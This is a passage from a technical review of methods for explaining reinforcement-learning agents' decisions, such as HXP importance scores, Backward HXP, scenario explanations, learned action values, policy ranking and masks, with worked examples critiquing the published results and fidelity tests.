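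Choosing the most probable transition at every step can also miss the most probable sequence, as Saulières and colleagues point out in their paper on backward explanations. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a state with three nearly equally likely successors, while the other has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single certain successor. The program takes the first path, whose two steps together have a probability of little more than 0.2, and ignores the second, which has a probability of 0.4. The program has more chances to miss the most probable sequence when there are more steps.

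Top-action agreement may fall in longer histories simply because there are more actions to confuse. With 12 actions, a random choice is right only 8% of the time, and near-ties for first place may be more common.

The similarity score can rise with the length of the history even when the explanation gets no better. Suppose one action has an exact score of 0.8 and all the others have 0, but the approximation gives every action 0 and so misses the only one that mattered. The similarity is 0.82 for a history of five steps, 0.88 for 12 steps, and 0.96 for 100 steps, which is higher than the average for 4L on the lake. The score rises because the formula spreads the same error over more actions. High similarity for long histories would therefore be weak evidence of a good explanation unless the study also reported top-action agreement or the importance lost.

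The results are also limited because every history ended with the predicate true. Such histories suit a user who wants to know why something happened, but a user may also want to know which action did most to bring the agent close to a goal it never reached. The scores for that kind of history are defined the same way, but their sizes and errors could be quite different.

Testing longer histories would take little compute in at least one of the three environments. On the lake, dynamic programming gives exact scores quickly even at a horizon of 50, so a researcher could compare last-n scores with exact ones for any n up to 49. This would show whether the errors keep growing or level off, and whether last-n still identifies the same most important action when it leaves out almost all the slides. The result would not carry over directly to Connect4.

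## Changing the question to keep the computation small

The last-n approximation makes HXP faster by leaving out scenarios. Saulières and his co-authors have also tried replacing the question with one that takes less computation. Their Backward HXP computes exact scores, but only over a few steps at a time and for a predicate that changes along the way. Their earlier Scenario-Explanation shows the user three possible futures instead of computing importance scores.

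### Working backward through a history

In Backward HXP, the program starts with the last l actions of the history, where l is a small number such as three or four. It computes their exact importance scores over a horizon of l steps and selects the action with the highest score. It then derives a new predicate from the state in which the agent took that action, describing what made the state useful. Next, it scores the l actions before the selected one for the new predicate, and the process repeats. Saulières and colleagues stop the program once it has examined every action or selected a state with a utility of 0.

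They illustrate this with the end of Bob's day, when he works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. His state has five yes-or-no features: he is hungry, he is happy, he is tired, his fridge is full, and his car has a full tank. At the end Bob is not hungry, and the user wants to know which actions were responsible.

With l = 4, the program first compares napping, eating, watering the plants and reading, and selects eating. Just before he ate, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge. He was neither happy nor tired, and the car's tank wasn't full, but none of this affects whether he will be hungry later. The new predicate is therefore "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge". The program scores working, shopping, watching television and napping for this predicate and selects shopping. The explanation is that Bob isn't hungry because he went shopping and then ate.

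Backward HXP can give a different answer from ordinary, or forward, HXP. Suppose Bob would have ordered a pizza if the fridge had been empty. Shopping would then have made no difference to whether he was hungry at the end, so forward HXP would score it 0. Backward HXP could still select it, because shopping filled the fridge. This may be the better answer for someone reconstructing how the evening went, but it is wrong for someone asking what Bob needed to do.

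The published pseudocode has a small error, which matters in this example. Its loop ends as soon as the next group of actions reaches the start of the history, before the program has scored that group. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would stop after selecting eating and never find shopping. The Connect4 and Drone Coverage results that Saulières and colleagues report fit the literal version, since neither includes scores for the first two of the 12 actions.

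### Turning a state into a predicate

The new predicate comes from a method for explaining classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to a class. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the class regardless of the other features. Such sets are often too large to be helpful. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a looser version, in which at least a fraction δ of the inputs that match on the chosen features must get the same class.

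In one example, a classifier has three features. Fixing the first and third guarantees the class. Fixing only the third leaves 16 possible inputs, 15 of which (93.75%) get the same class. The third feature alone is therefore a sufficient explanation at a threshold of δ = 0.93.

To use this for an agent, Saulières and colleagues define a classifier that compares states. If s is the state in which the agent took the selected action, any other state x belongs to the class "true" when its utility is at least as high as that of s. A set of features X then qualifies if:

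(number of states that match s on X and have u(x) ≥ u(s)) / (number of states that match s on X) ≥ δ

In Bob's case, fixing "hungry" and "full fridge" leaves three features free, so there are eight possible states. With δ = 1, all eight must be at least as useful as the state Bob was in. With δ = 0.8, seven are enough. A lower δ usually lets the program drop more features, which makes the predicate more general but the guarantee weaker.

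The proportion counts every matching state equally, including states the agent would never reach. A predicate could pass the test because most of the unreachable states are useful, even if most of the reachable ones are not.

A single state can have several minimal explanations, so the full definition joins them all with "or". Even then, it covers only states that resemble s in some sufficient respect. For example, Bob might have been just as likely to end the day without hunger if he had not been hungry at the start, but no explanation built from a state in which he is hungry includes that possibility.

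### Where the approximation returns

The number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Saulières and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent sets the values of n features one at a time and succeeds if the total is high enough. With 21 features, the agent can still succeed with its last assignment as long as at least ten of the first 20 features are 1. If all 20 are 1, each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten of them is a separate minimal explanation.

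The program therefore computes only one explanation. In this problem, that explanation would require ten particular features to be 1, although any ten of the first 20 would do. About 59% of the ways to set those 20 features satisfy the full predicate, but only about 0.1% satisfy the single explanation. An earlier action may then appear to have almost no effect on the predicate, because the single explanation excludes nearly all the states that satisfy the full one.

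To find one explanation, the program starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn. It leaves a feature out if the proportion stays at or above δ and puts it back otherwise. The result is locally minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining feature would push the proportion below δ, although removing several at once might keep it at or above δ. Suppose two features have ten possible values each, and a state is as useful as s if both features match s or neither does. Fixing both features gives a proportion of 100%, fixing one gives 10%, and fixing neither gives 82%. With δ = 0.8, the program keeps both features although it needs neither.

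Such cases seem to be rare for ordinary classifiers. Izza and colleagues found that locally minimal explanations usually had no smaller explanation inside them, and *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) reports that they are often not much larger than the smallest possible ones. Neither result is about classifiers that compare an agent's utilities, so both are only indirect evidence about Backward HXP. The order in which the program tries to remove features can also change the predicate, and therefore the actions the user sees. Saulières and colleagues suggest, as future work, using a heuristic to choose the order.

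Even one locally minimal explanation is hard to compute exactly. Saulières and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of features is such an explanation is #P-hard, because the program has to count the states that are useful enough. Setting δ = 1 makes the decision easier, since a single counterexample is enough to rule out a set of features, but they found that this often makes the predicates too specific.

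Saulières and colleagues show that the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of a state. The running time may grow exponentially with that size but only polynomially with the length of the history, an improvement on forward HXP. This makes the calculation easy for Bob, who has 32 possible states. The theorem is of little practical help for Connect4, whose board has 42 cells with three possible contents each, or about 10²⁰ combinations.

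In their experiments, Saulières and colleagues therefore estimated each proportion from at most ten sampled states. With δ = 0.8 and ten samples, the program removes a feature if at least eight of them are useful enough. It wrongly removes the feature 17% of the time if the true proportion is 0.6, and wrongly keeps it 7% of the time if the true proportion is 0.9. In Connect4 the program runs this test for each of the 42 cells, so it would keep about three cells unnecessarily if every true proportion were 0.9. With δ = 1, all ten samples must be useful enough, but a set with a true proportion of 0.9 still passes 35% of the time, so passing doesn't guarantee that the true proportion is 1.

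More samples would help, but each one requires computing a utility. For l = 3 in Connect4, scoring three actions takes up to 7,203 scenarios (3 × 7 × 343). Building the predicate takes up to 144,060 scenarios (42 × 10 × 343), 20 times as many. Four rounds of both steps take up to about 605,000 scenarios, roughly as many as forward HXP needs for a five-move history. For the whole 12-move history, forward HXP could need more than a trillion.

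### Three histories of 12 actions

Saulières and colleagues demonstrate the method on one history from each of their three environments. The lake's state had only one feature, the cell number, which left little to generalize, so they added the agent's previous cell, a nearby hole, the distance from the start and the total number of holes. The last four columns of the table show the highest score in each group of actions, first for the original predicate and then for the ones derived from it.

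| Environment and original predicate | Settings | Time | Original | First new | Second new | Third new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, reach the goal | l = 4, δ = 0.7 | 2 s | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0 | – |
| Connect4, win | l = 3, δ = 0.8 | 10 s | 0.726 | 0.113 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drone Coverage, Blue has perfect cover | l = 3, δ = 1 | 13 s | 0.114 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The program runs quickly for histories of this length, and its first new predicates are sensible. On the lake, it reduces the state before the final action to "13 cells from the start", which is general enough to give the earlier actions meaningful scores. In Connect4, the first new predicate ignores a large part of the board. Saulières and colleagues report that almost all the selected moves helped to set up the winning line, although the program scored only the last three for winning.

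On the lake and in Connect4, the scores become less informative as the program goes further back. The second new predicate on the lake specifies the agent's cell, its previous cell and the nearby hole. Whatever the agent does, it is unlikely to be in exactly that situation four steps later, so every score is close to 0. The program still selects the highest score, which is 0, and then stops because the utility is also 0, leaving the first five actions unexamined.

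In Connect4, the second new predicate is so specific that it fixes the exact board, given the number of tokens in play and the height of each column. The highest score for it is 0.003. With equally likely replies, each of the 343 scenarios contributes 0.0029, so the move may have been selected because of just one possible sequence of play. A score of 0.003 is hardly enough to call an action important, so a minimum score for selection would be an easy safeguard.

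The scores are less regular in Drone Coverage, where the highest score drops to 0.008 and then rises to 0.090. Scores in different columns refer to different predicates, so the rise doesn't mean that the earlier action mattered more for Blue's cover. In the group where the highest score is 0.008, the next highest is 0.006. This difference of 0.002 determined which state supplied the next predicate, and therefore everything the program found further back.

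δ can also be misread. Saulières and colleagues describe the first new Connect4 predicate as giving the agent at least an 80% chance of winning, but by their definition, at least 80% of the matching positions are as good as the one in the history. The score of 0.726 implies that the agent won from that position with a probability of at least 0.726. If the probability was exactly 0.726, the average probability of winning over the matching positions could be as low as 0.58, even without sampling error.

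A longer horizon gives the agent more time to satisfy a specific predicate, but the scores still fell in earlier runs with l = 4, and the extra step added a lot of computation time. Slides by Saulières and colleagues show these runs. For a Connect4 game with 13 moves by the agent, the explanation took 112 seconds, and the highest scores were 0.367 for winning and then 0.0002 and 0.0004. In Dynamic Obstacles, an agent that sees a seven-by-seven area has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. That explanation took 370 seconds for 14 actions, and the highest scores fell from 0.48 to 0.139, 0.012 and 0.006.

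Saulières and colleagues acknowledge that predicates can be too specific. They also warn, more generally, that the link to the user's question weakens with every round, because if the first new predicate is a possible cause of the outcome, the next one is only a possible cause of a possible cause.

They don't measure how often Backward HXP selects the same actions as forward HXP. The comparison would have been easy on the lake, because dynamic programming gives exact forward scores quickly even with the added features. Some disagreement would be legitimate, as the example of Bob's pizza shows, but the comparison would show whether the actions that Backward HXP selects early in a history affected the final result. The published examples show that the method is fast and give some reason to trust its selections near the end of a history, but there is little reason to trust the earlier ones.

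### Three futures instead of a score

Saulières and colleagues designed Scenario-Explanation to answer the question of what is likely to happen from a single state if the agent continues with its current policy. The user sees the best, worst and most probable scenarios of length k. By default, the best and worst scenarios are those with the highest and lowest reward at the last step.

A worst case that depends on very unlikely events may be of little interest, so the definition includes two filters. A transition counts as credible only if its probability is at least α times that of the most probable transition from the same state and action. For policies that choose at random, β sets the same kind of threshold for the agent's actions. In Drone Coverage, the wind pushes in one of four directions, with probabilities ranging from 0.1 (left) to 0.4 (right). Setting α = 0.5 excludes only the push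 to the left, α = 1 keeps only the push to the right, and α = 0 keeps all four.

The threshold is relative, so at least one transition always remains. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would remove every transition in an environment with 100 equally likely outcomes. The relative filter removes none in that environment or on the more slippery lake.

Saulières and colleagues prove, with a version of the clique construction, that finding the best or worst case is W[1]-hard for any α and β. The same holds for the most probable scenario if α is below 1. As with importance scores, this result is about environments in general. When the states fit in a table, the backward calculation described earlier can find the exact best and worst cases by taking the maximum or minimum over the next states instead of the weighted average. On an eight-by-eight lake with a horizon of five, this takes fewer than a thousand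 comparisons.

### Training the environment as an opponent

For larger problems, Saulières and colleagues treat the environment as a second agent. Its state consists of the original agent's state and the action that agent has just chosen, and its action is to choose which of the possible transitions happens. The environment agent is trained either to make the original agent do badly (a hostile environment) or to help it (a favorable one). On the lake, the hostile environment gets a reward of 1 when the original agent falls into a hole and −1 when it reaches the goal. In Drone Coverage, the hostile wind's reward is the exact opposite of the drone's.

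After training, the program produces a scenario by alternating between the two policies, looking up the agent's action and then the environment's response at each step. The computation grows linearly with the number of steps, k. To look for the most probable scenario, the program takes the most probable transition at each step, which requires no further training. As in last-n, this can miss the most probable sequence.

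The two environments must first be trained, using the same algorithm as the original agent. Saulières and colleagues point out that this doesn't change how training time grows with the size of the problem. It could still mean roughly three training runs instead of one, and a team that updates its agent's policy would need to retrain both environments. The extra training is easier to justify for someone who wants many explanations of the same policy.

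The learned environments also leave out the α filter. In the hostile scenario, the learned policy replaces the original transition probabilities, so the wind may push a drone left at every step. Under the original probabilities, the chance of this happening to a single drone over six steps is one in a million. A program could enforce the filter by removing unlikely wind directions, but the experiments allowed all four.

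Simulating a hostile environment means searching for the kind of event that last-n leaves out, such as a slide into a hole on one of the last steps, but it shows the user only that a fall is possible. If there is a hole just to the agent's left, the worst case is the same whether it moves left, up or down, although moving left is three times as likely as moving up or down to put it in the hole on that step. So the three scenarios can't replace an importance score, even if all three are exactly right.

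### Comparison with 10,000 random scenarios

Saulières and colleagues tested the method on the more slippery lake with k = 5 and in Drone Coverage with k = 6. From each starting state, they generated 10,000 random scenarios using the agent's policy and the true transition probabilities. A hostile scenario's score is the share of random scenarios that turned out no worse for the agent, and a favorable scenario's score is the share that turned out no better. The best score for both is 1. The most probable scenario's score is the difference between its quality and the average quality of the random scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best.

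Quality in Drone Coverage is the combined reward of the four drones at the last step. On the lake, most scenarios end before the agent reaches the goal and would score 0 on reward alone, so quality there also includes a fraction of the agent's estimate of how promising the final state is. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Environment | Starting states | Favorable | Hostile | Most probable |
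|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 7 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0.211 (0.115) |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 20 | 0.824 (0.281) | 0.828 (0.346) | 0.080 (0.090) |
| Drone Coverage | 30 | 0.919 (0.198) | 0.936 (0.080) | 0.034 (0.040) |

On the small lake, the perfect scores are convincing. There are at most 243 scenarios from any start, each with a probability of at least 1/243. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains them all, so a scenario that no sampled scenario beats is the true extreme. The test generated about 40 times as many scenarios as existed, and listing them all would have given the exact answer without any training.

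The averages for the larger lake include some very low scores. Saulières and colleagues report that more than 75% of the hostile scenarios scored 1. With 20 starts and an average of 0.828, exactly 16 must have scored 1, so the other four averaged about 0.14. From those four starts, about 86% of random scenarios ended worse than the hostile scenario, which was meant to show the worst case.

Saulières and colleagues' explanation is that some starts were in a part of the lake that the agent had learned to avoid. The environments are trained against the agent's finished policy, so their training includes few examples from places the agent seldom visits. This is a weakness in a method for finding worst cases, because a competent agent seldom visits dangerous places, and a reviewer may be most interested in what happens when it does.

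A simple alternative is to draw M random rollouts and show the user the worst one, which has an expected hostile score of at least M/(M + 1). Five rollouts are enough to match the learned environments' average score on the larger lake, and 15 are enough in Drone Coverage. The learned environments do better than this in most states, where they find a scenario that none of the 10,000 rollouts beats, but much worse in a few. A program could easily combine the two methods by also drawing some rollouts and showing whichever scenario is more extreme.

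In Drone Coverage, the favorable scenarios had perfect scores in 24 of the 30 configurations. This result is less impressive because the most probable scenario already reached the maximum reward, which no scenario can exceed, in 21 of them. The most probable wind would therefore have earned a perfect favorable score there without any training.

A perfect hostile score is also weaker evidence here than on the lake. With the wind varying for all four drones, six steps allow up to 256⁶ (about 280 trillion) scenarios, and the sample contains 10,000. If none of them is worse than the hostile scenario, the probability that a random scenario is worse is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but it may not be 0. Suppose the true worst case is a collision that happens only if the wind pushes each of two drones left three times in a row. Its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the random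 sample has only a 1% chance of including it. A hostile environment that had never learned to cause this collision could still receive a perfect score.

The score for the most probable scenario has a different flaw: it measures whether the scenario's quality is close to average, not how probable the scenario is. If half of all scenarios end at the goal and half in a hole, no scenario is close to the average, however probable it is.

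Saulières and colleagues note that a larger k would add little computing time, although longer scenarios are harder to read. *Predictive Explanations for and by Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) adds a dynamic programming algorithm that finds an optimal summary of a long scenario. This summary makes the scenario easier to follow but can't make it a better approximation of the worst case.

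The method may also help developers find faults in a policy. Saulières and colleagues designed a seven-by-seven lake on which a well-trained agent can avoid every hole. The hostile environment learned nothing there because it never made the agent fall. They regard this as strong evidence that the policy is good, and on this lake it probably is, but a badly trained hostile environment would also have failed to make the agent fall. The lake has only 49 cells, so an exact check of whether the policy could ever reach a hole would settle the question almost immediately.

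## Importance estimated from learned values, altered policies and masks

Most of the methods described so far generate new scenarios for every action they score. A program can avoid much of this work by using estimates the agent learned in training, or by learning once which states matter and reusing the result for every history. These shortcuts need no transition function, so they also work where an exact score can't be computed, but without an exact score to compare against, their accuracy is hard to check.

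### Gaps between learned values

Many agents learn to estimate the action value, Q(s, a), of every action available in a state. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, uses these estimates to choose moments for a short summary of an agent's behavior. It ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest action values, the measure discussed earlier. Amitai and colleagues describe other versions that subtract the value of the second-best action instead of the lowest. Either gap takes a single query to a network that the agent already has, so this method needs the least computation of any in this report.

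As in HXP, estimation errors shared by all actions cancel out, but errors that differ between actions carry over into the gap. Suppose four actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. All four estimates agree only one time in eight, so the estimated gap averages 0.175, although the true gap is 0.

A worse problem is that the agent chooses its actions with the same estimates. Suppose moving left has a true value of 0.3 and moving right 0.8, but the agent has learned values of 0.9 and 0.8. It moves left, which is 0.1 better than moving right according to the estimates but actually 0.5 worse. Rollouts would reveal the mistake because they simulate what follows each action. Someone investigating a failure should therefore be wary of learned values, since the error that caused the failure may also be in the explanation.

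Amitai and colleagues simulate the alternatives, as described earlier, but their method, COViz, still uses learned values to select the moments for a summary. Let V be the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. The program compares the states reached k steps after the chosen action p and after the alternative q:

Im(s) = |V(state after p) − V(state after q)|

They had also tried the gap between action values. It selected states where the car had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so the two videos looked almost identical.

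The formula leaves out the rewards collected during the k steps, and because it takes the absolute value, it does not show which action was better. Each comparison also uses only one simulated future per action. The extra computation is modest. With 200 recorded runs of at most 80 steps each and k = 7, the program simulates at most 112,000 additional steps, and only once.

In two user studies, participants watched three simulated cars that had different reward functions and judged which of two behaviors, such as speed or changing lanes, each car valued more. Some participants saw COViz videos, some saw reward decomposition (a bar chart of how much each kind of reward contributes to an action's estimated value), and some saw both. The first study also had a group that saw only a summary of the car's behavior. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

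| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people, one explanation each) | Study 2 (49 people, all three explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, and the two single explanations did not differ significantly. Participants' preferences were nearly the reverse. In the second study, 28 of the 49 ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last.

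Amitai and colleagues write that each explanation alone led to better results than random guessing, but they don't give the chance level. If every question had two possible answers, guessing would have scored 0.5, more than either explanation achieved. The reward function gives the studies a known correct answer about what the car is rewarded for, but not about how much any one action mattered. Nobody compared the importance formula or the gap with an exact score.

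### Learning what happens at each future step

An action value adds up everything that will follow, so it doesn't show when anything happens. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train a separate estimate for every future step. For an event such as running out of fuel, the program learns Q_h(s, a), the expected number of times the event occurs in the first h steps after action a. Whenever it observes a move from s to s′, it sets o to 1 if the event occurred and to 0 otherwise, draws the next action a′ from the policy, and updates the estimate:

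Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α × [o + Q_{h−1}(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the discrepancy that each update corrects. The probability of the event at step h is Q_h − Q_{h−1}. If the event is "the predicate is true after this step", this probability is HXP's utility for horizon h. Subtracting the average utility of the other actions from it would give the importance score.

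Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. Each move has a 0.1 probability of failing because of traffic, and a failed move still uses fuel. With ten units of fuel, the estimates show that the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step four or five and finish at step nine or ten. With nine units, it will probably refuel first and finish after step 23. The estimates also cover actions that the policy would not take, because the program explores at random during training.

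Once trained, the estimates provide explanations without any simulation, but they take many steps to train. For the taxi, the estimates for each event took five million steps, compared with 500,000 for the policy.

The taxi problem is small enough for dynamic programming, so Ruggeri and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact probabilities. No other method in this section was checked directly against exact values. The typical errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors, and the largest errors are averages over ten training runs.

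| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refueling | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

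The explanations are reliable on average, which supports the conclusion of Ruggeri and colleagues that they are reliable, but the largest errors matter to someone investigating one decision. Comparing two actions combines the errors of both, so the estimated effect of an action on the probability of running out of fuel at a given step could be off by about 0.5 in the worst case.

The small typical errors for running out of fuel are also less impressive than they look, because this event is rare at any given step. If one prediction in a thousand had a true probability of 0.1 and all the others 0, a program that always predicted 0 would have a typical error of 0.003. The estimates start at zero before training, and Ruggeri and colleagues found that the remaining errors were mainly underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when the event is an unlikely failure.

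### Replacing decisions and counting failures

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapted fault localization, a technique from software testing. A tester runs a program on many inputs and looks for lines of code that ran more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Pouget and colleagues run an agent many times and look for states where interfering with the agent's choice correlates with failure.

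When the agent enters a state for the first time in a run, the program replaces its action with a default action with probability μ, which was 0.2 in most tests. The default is usually to repeat the previous action. If the agent returns to the same state, the program makes the same decision again. A run passes if it meets a condition set by the user, such as a minimum reward. For each state, let F_r and P_r be the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the program replaced the action, and F_k and P_k the numbers in which it kept the action. One of the four ranking formulas, called Ochiai, is:

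score(s) = F_r / √((F_r + F_k) × (F_r + P_r))

Suppose an agent passes through a corridor and a corner in each of 100 runs, of which 30 fail:

| State | Replaced, failed | Replaced, passed | Kept, failed | Kept, passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 16 | 4 | 14 | 66 | 0.65 |
| Corridor | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 | 0.24 |

The corner correctly ranks first, because an agent that repeats its previous action there misses the turn. In the corridor, 30% of runs fail whether or not the program interferes, so the difference in probability is 0, yet the score is 0.24. The order of the states is therefore meaningful, but the size of a score is hard to interpret.

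The paper's printed definitions swap the counts for kept and replaced actions. Taken literally, they would give the corridor 0.49 and the corner 0.29. The program presumably uses the counts as described above, since its rankings did far better than random ones.

Replacing several decisions in the same run can detect the importance of redundant decisions, which HXP misses because it replaces one decision at a time. In the earlier example, a robot presses a button five times although one press is enough, and HXP scores every press 0. Suppose the default action is not to press, μ is 0.5, and the five presses happen in different states. One run in 32 then fails, and all five presses are missing from every failing run. Each press scores 0.25, twice as much as a decision that has no effect. However, each decision's score depends on what else the program replaced, and the score for a rarely visited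 state may rest on only a few replacements.

The ranking covers the whole policy, so a user computes it only once. This took about 29 minutes for MiniGrid, a set of small mazes, and 10 minutes for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Both used 5,000 runs. Most Atari games took about half an hour.

Pouget and colleagues regard an exact ranking as intractable for all but very simple policies, so they tested theirs indirectly. They kept the agent's own actions only in the highest-ranked states, used the default everywhere else, and measured how many states they had to keep to recover 90% of the original reward. These are some of the results:

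| Environment | States kept, using the ranking | States kept, in random order | Steps that still used the agent's own action, using the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% |

The ranking is clearly informative, but the first column makes the policies look simpler than they are. In Space Invaders, the agent spends nearly all its time in the 30% of states it needs. The test also favors the ranking by using whichever of the four formulas did best at each point. In six of the 23 Atari games, the altered policy never recovered 90% of the reward, partly because it kept reaching states the program had not ranked.

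*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) uses a score much closer to HXP's. It estimates the expected reward when the agent takes its own action at one step, then subtracts the average reward when it takes a random action there instead. If the random choice can include the agent's own action, then with four actions each score is three quarters of what it would be against the other three alone, so the order of the decisions doesn't change. On 20 mazes with lava, this ranking recovered reward about as well as the fault-localization ranking.

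The two methods calculate importance quite differently, but keeping their highest-ranked decisions produced similar rewards, so recovering reward is weak evidence that either score is right. A single seven-by-seven maze has at most 196 combinations of cell and direction, so for a policy without memory, exact scores for replacing one decision at a time would have been easy to compute, but neither paper reports any.

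### Predicting the reward and masking actions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, need only recorded episodes and their final rewards. They train a model to predict the reward from the whole episode. A neural network and a statistical model called a Gaussian process turn each step t into a number f_t, taking into account similarities between steps and between episodes. The last part of the model is a weighted sum:

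predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weights are the importance scores. In the main version they are the same for all episodes, so the fortieth step has the same weight in every game, although Guo and colleagues also describe ways to adjust the explanation to one episode. The learned predictor can make errors, but a more basic problem is that a step can predict the result without influencing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Those steps indicate that the agent is losing, but if the ball was already out of reach, no action could have changed the result and an exact importance score would be 0.

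Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene in the agent's actions instead. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a different one at random. Its training minimizes:

|average reward with the mask − average reward without it|

The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action unchanged. The objective also includes a term that favors replacing more actions, because a mask that replaced none would preserve the reward perfectly. The published settings give this term a weight of zero in five of the ten test games, so in those games the objective does not rule out a mask that replaces nothing.

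Training took from 800 steps for CartPole to 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II. After training, scoring a state takes one query to the mask. Across the ten games, the mask changed the average reward by a mean of about 5% and a maximum of 15%.

A mask trained to preserve the average reward can miss actions that mattered in a particular history. If a dangerous state occurs in one game in a thousand and a random action there always loses, masking it lowers the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training could easily miss such a small change and mark the state as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that effects can cancel. If randomizing one action raises the expected reward by 0.2 and randomizing another lowers it by 0.2, the mask can replace both without changing the average. When the robot presses its button five times, the mask can keep any one press and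 replace the other four, so five equally useful actions may get very different scores.

Later methods trained masks more efficiently or extended them to new settings. *RICE* (2024) uses a standard training algorithm and gives the mask a bonus for each action it replaces. It reports explanations about as good as StateMask's with much more efficient training. This simpler objective may suit strong agents better than weak ones, since Cheng and colleagues had found that a mask trained to maximize reward, instead of preserving it, gave worse explanations of poorly trained agents. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts the reward from video alone, then uses masks to find the frames the prediction depends on. As with EDGE, a frame may matter to the prediction even if no action in it affected the result.

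*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends masks to groups of agents that share information about important states. Its training objective also includes explanation quality, which the paper calls fidelity. The paper reports fidelity between 0.83 and 0.91 in Connect4, depending on one setting. These scores are weaker evidence because the method was trained to achieve high fidelity.

### What a fidelity test measures

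Guo and colleagues introduced the fidelity test that Cheng and colleagues later used. The program takes the steps with the highest importance in a recorded episode, for example the top 10%, and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the recorded actions up to the start of that run, takes random actions until the end of it, and then lets the agent finish the game. If l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change, the score is:

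fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / T)

This is the StateMask version, in which a higher score is better. EDGE reverses the sign. If five random actions in a game of 100 steps change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.05), or about 2.3. Ten random actions that change the reward by the full maximum get the same score, because the test measures the effect relative to the number of random actions.

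StateMask had the highest fidelity of the methods compared in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues also randomized the most important steps in 500 games and measured how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points:

| Game and share of steps randomized | EDGE | State value | Action-value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Connect4, 10% | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
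| DouDizhu (a card game), 10% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II, 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II, 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

For the state-value column, Cheng and colleagues rank states by V(s) and cite HIGHLIGHTS as the source. But V(s) is high whenever the agent is winning, even if its choice makes no difference, so the column doesn't test HIGHLIGHTS. The next column, from the LazyMDP method, is closer to HIGHLIGHTS because it subtracts the average action value from the highest.

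StateMask's advantage in Pong is convincingly large, but in Connect4 it leads EDGE by only two points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Randomizing 30% of the steps in StarCraft II makes all four explanations look equally good, probably because almost any agent would lose after so many random actions. The main comparisons don't include a baseline of randomly chosen steps, which would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the explanation's choice of steps and how much from the random actions themselves.

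None of these papers compares its scores with exact ones. A high fidelity score can't replace that comparison, because the fidelity test changes several actions together, whereas an exact importance score measures the effect of changing one. For example, randomizing all five button presses could make the robot fail, so an explanation that marks all five may have high fidelity even though HXP's exact score for each is 0. Both results are correct because the presses mattered as a group but no single press was necessary.

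An explanation can also do well on the test while ranking the actions wrongly. Suppose three consecutive actions have exact scores of 0.6, 0 and 0, and an explanation gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If all three are among its top steps, the program randomizes the same run as it would for the exact scores and measures the same drop in reward, but a user who asks for the most important action gets the third instead of the first. Conversely, an explanation can do badly even if it ranks two decisive moves first, when those moves are far apart. If the longest run among its top steps contains three harmless actions, the test randomizes those and misses both decisive moves. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs per episode as an improvement.

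The absolute value of d drops the sign, so replacing a bad action with a better one counts the same as replacing a good action with a worse one, while an exact score distinguishes these two cases.

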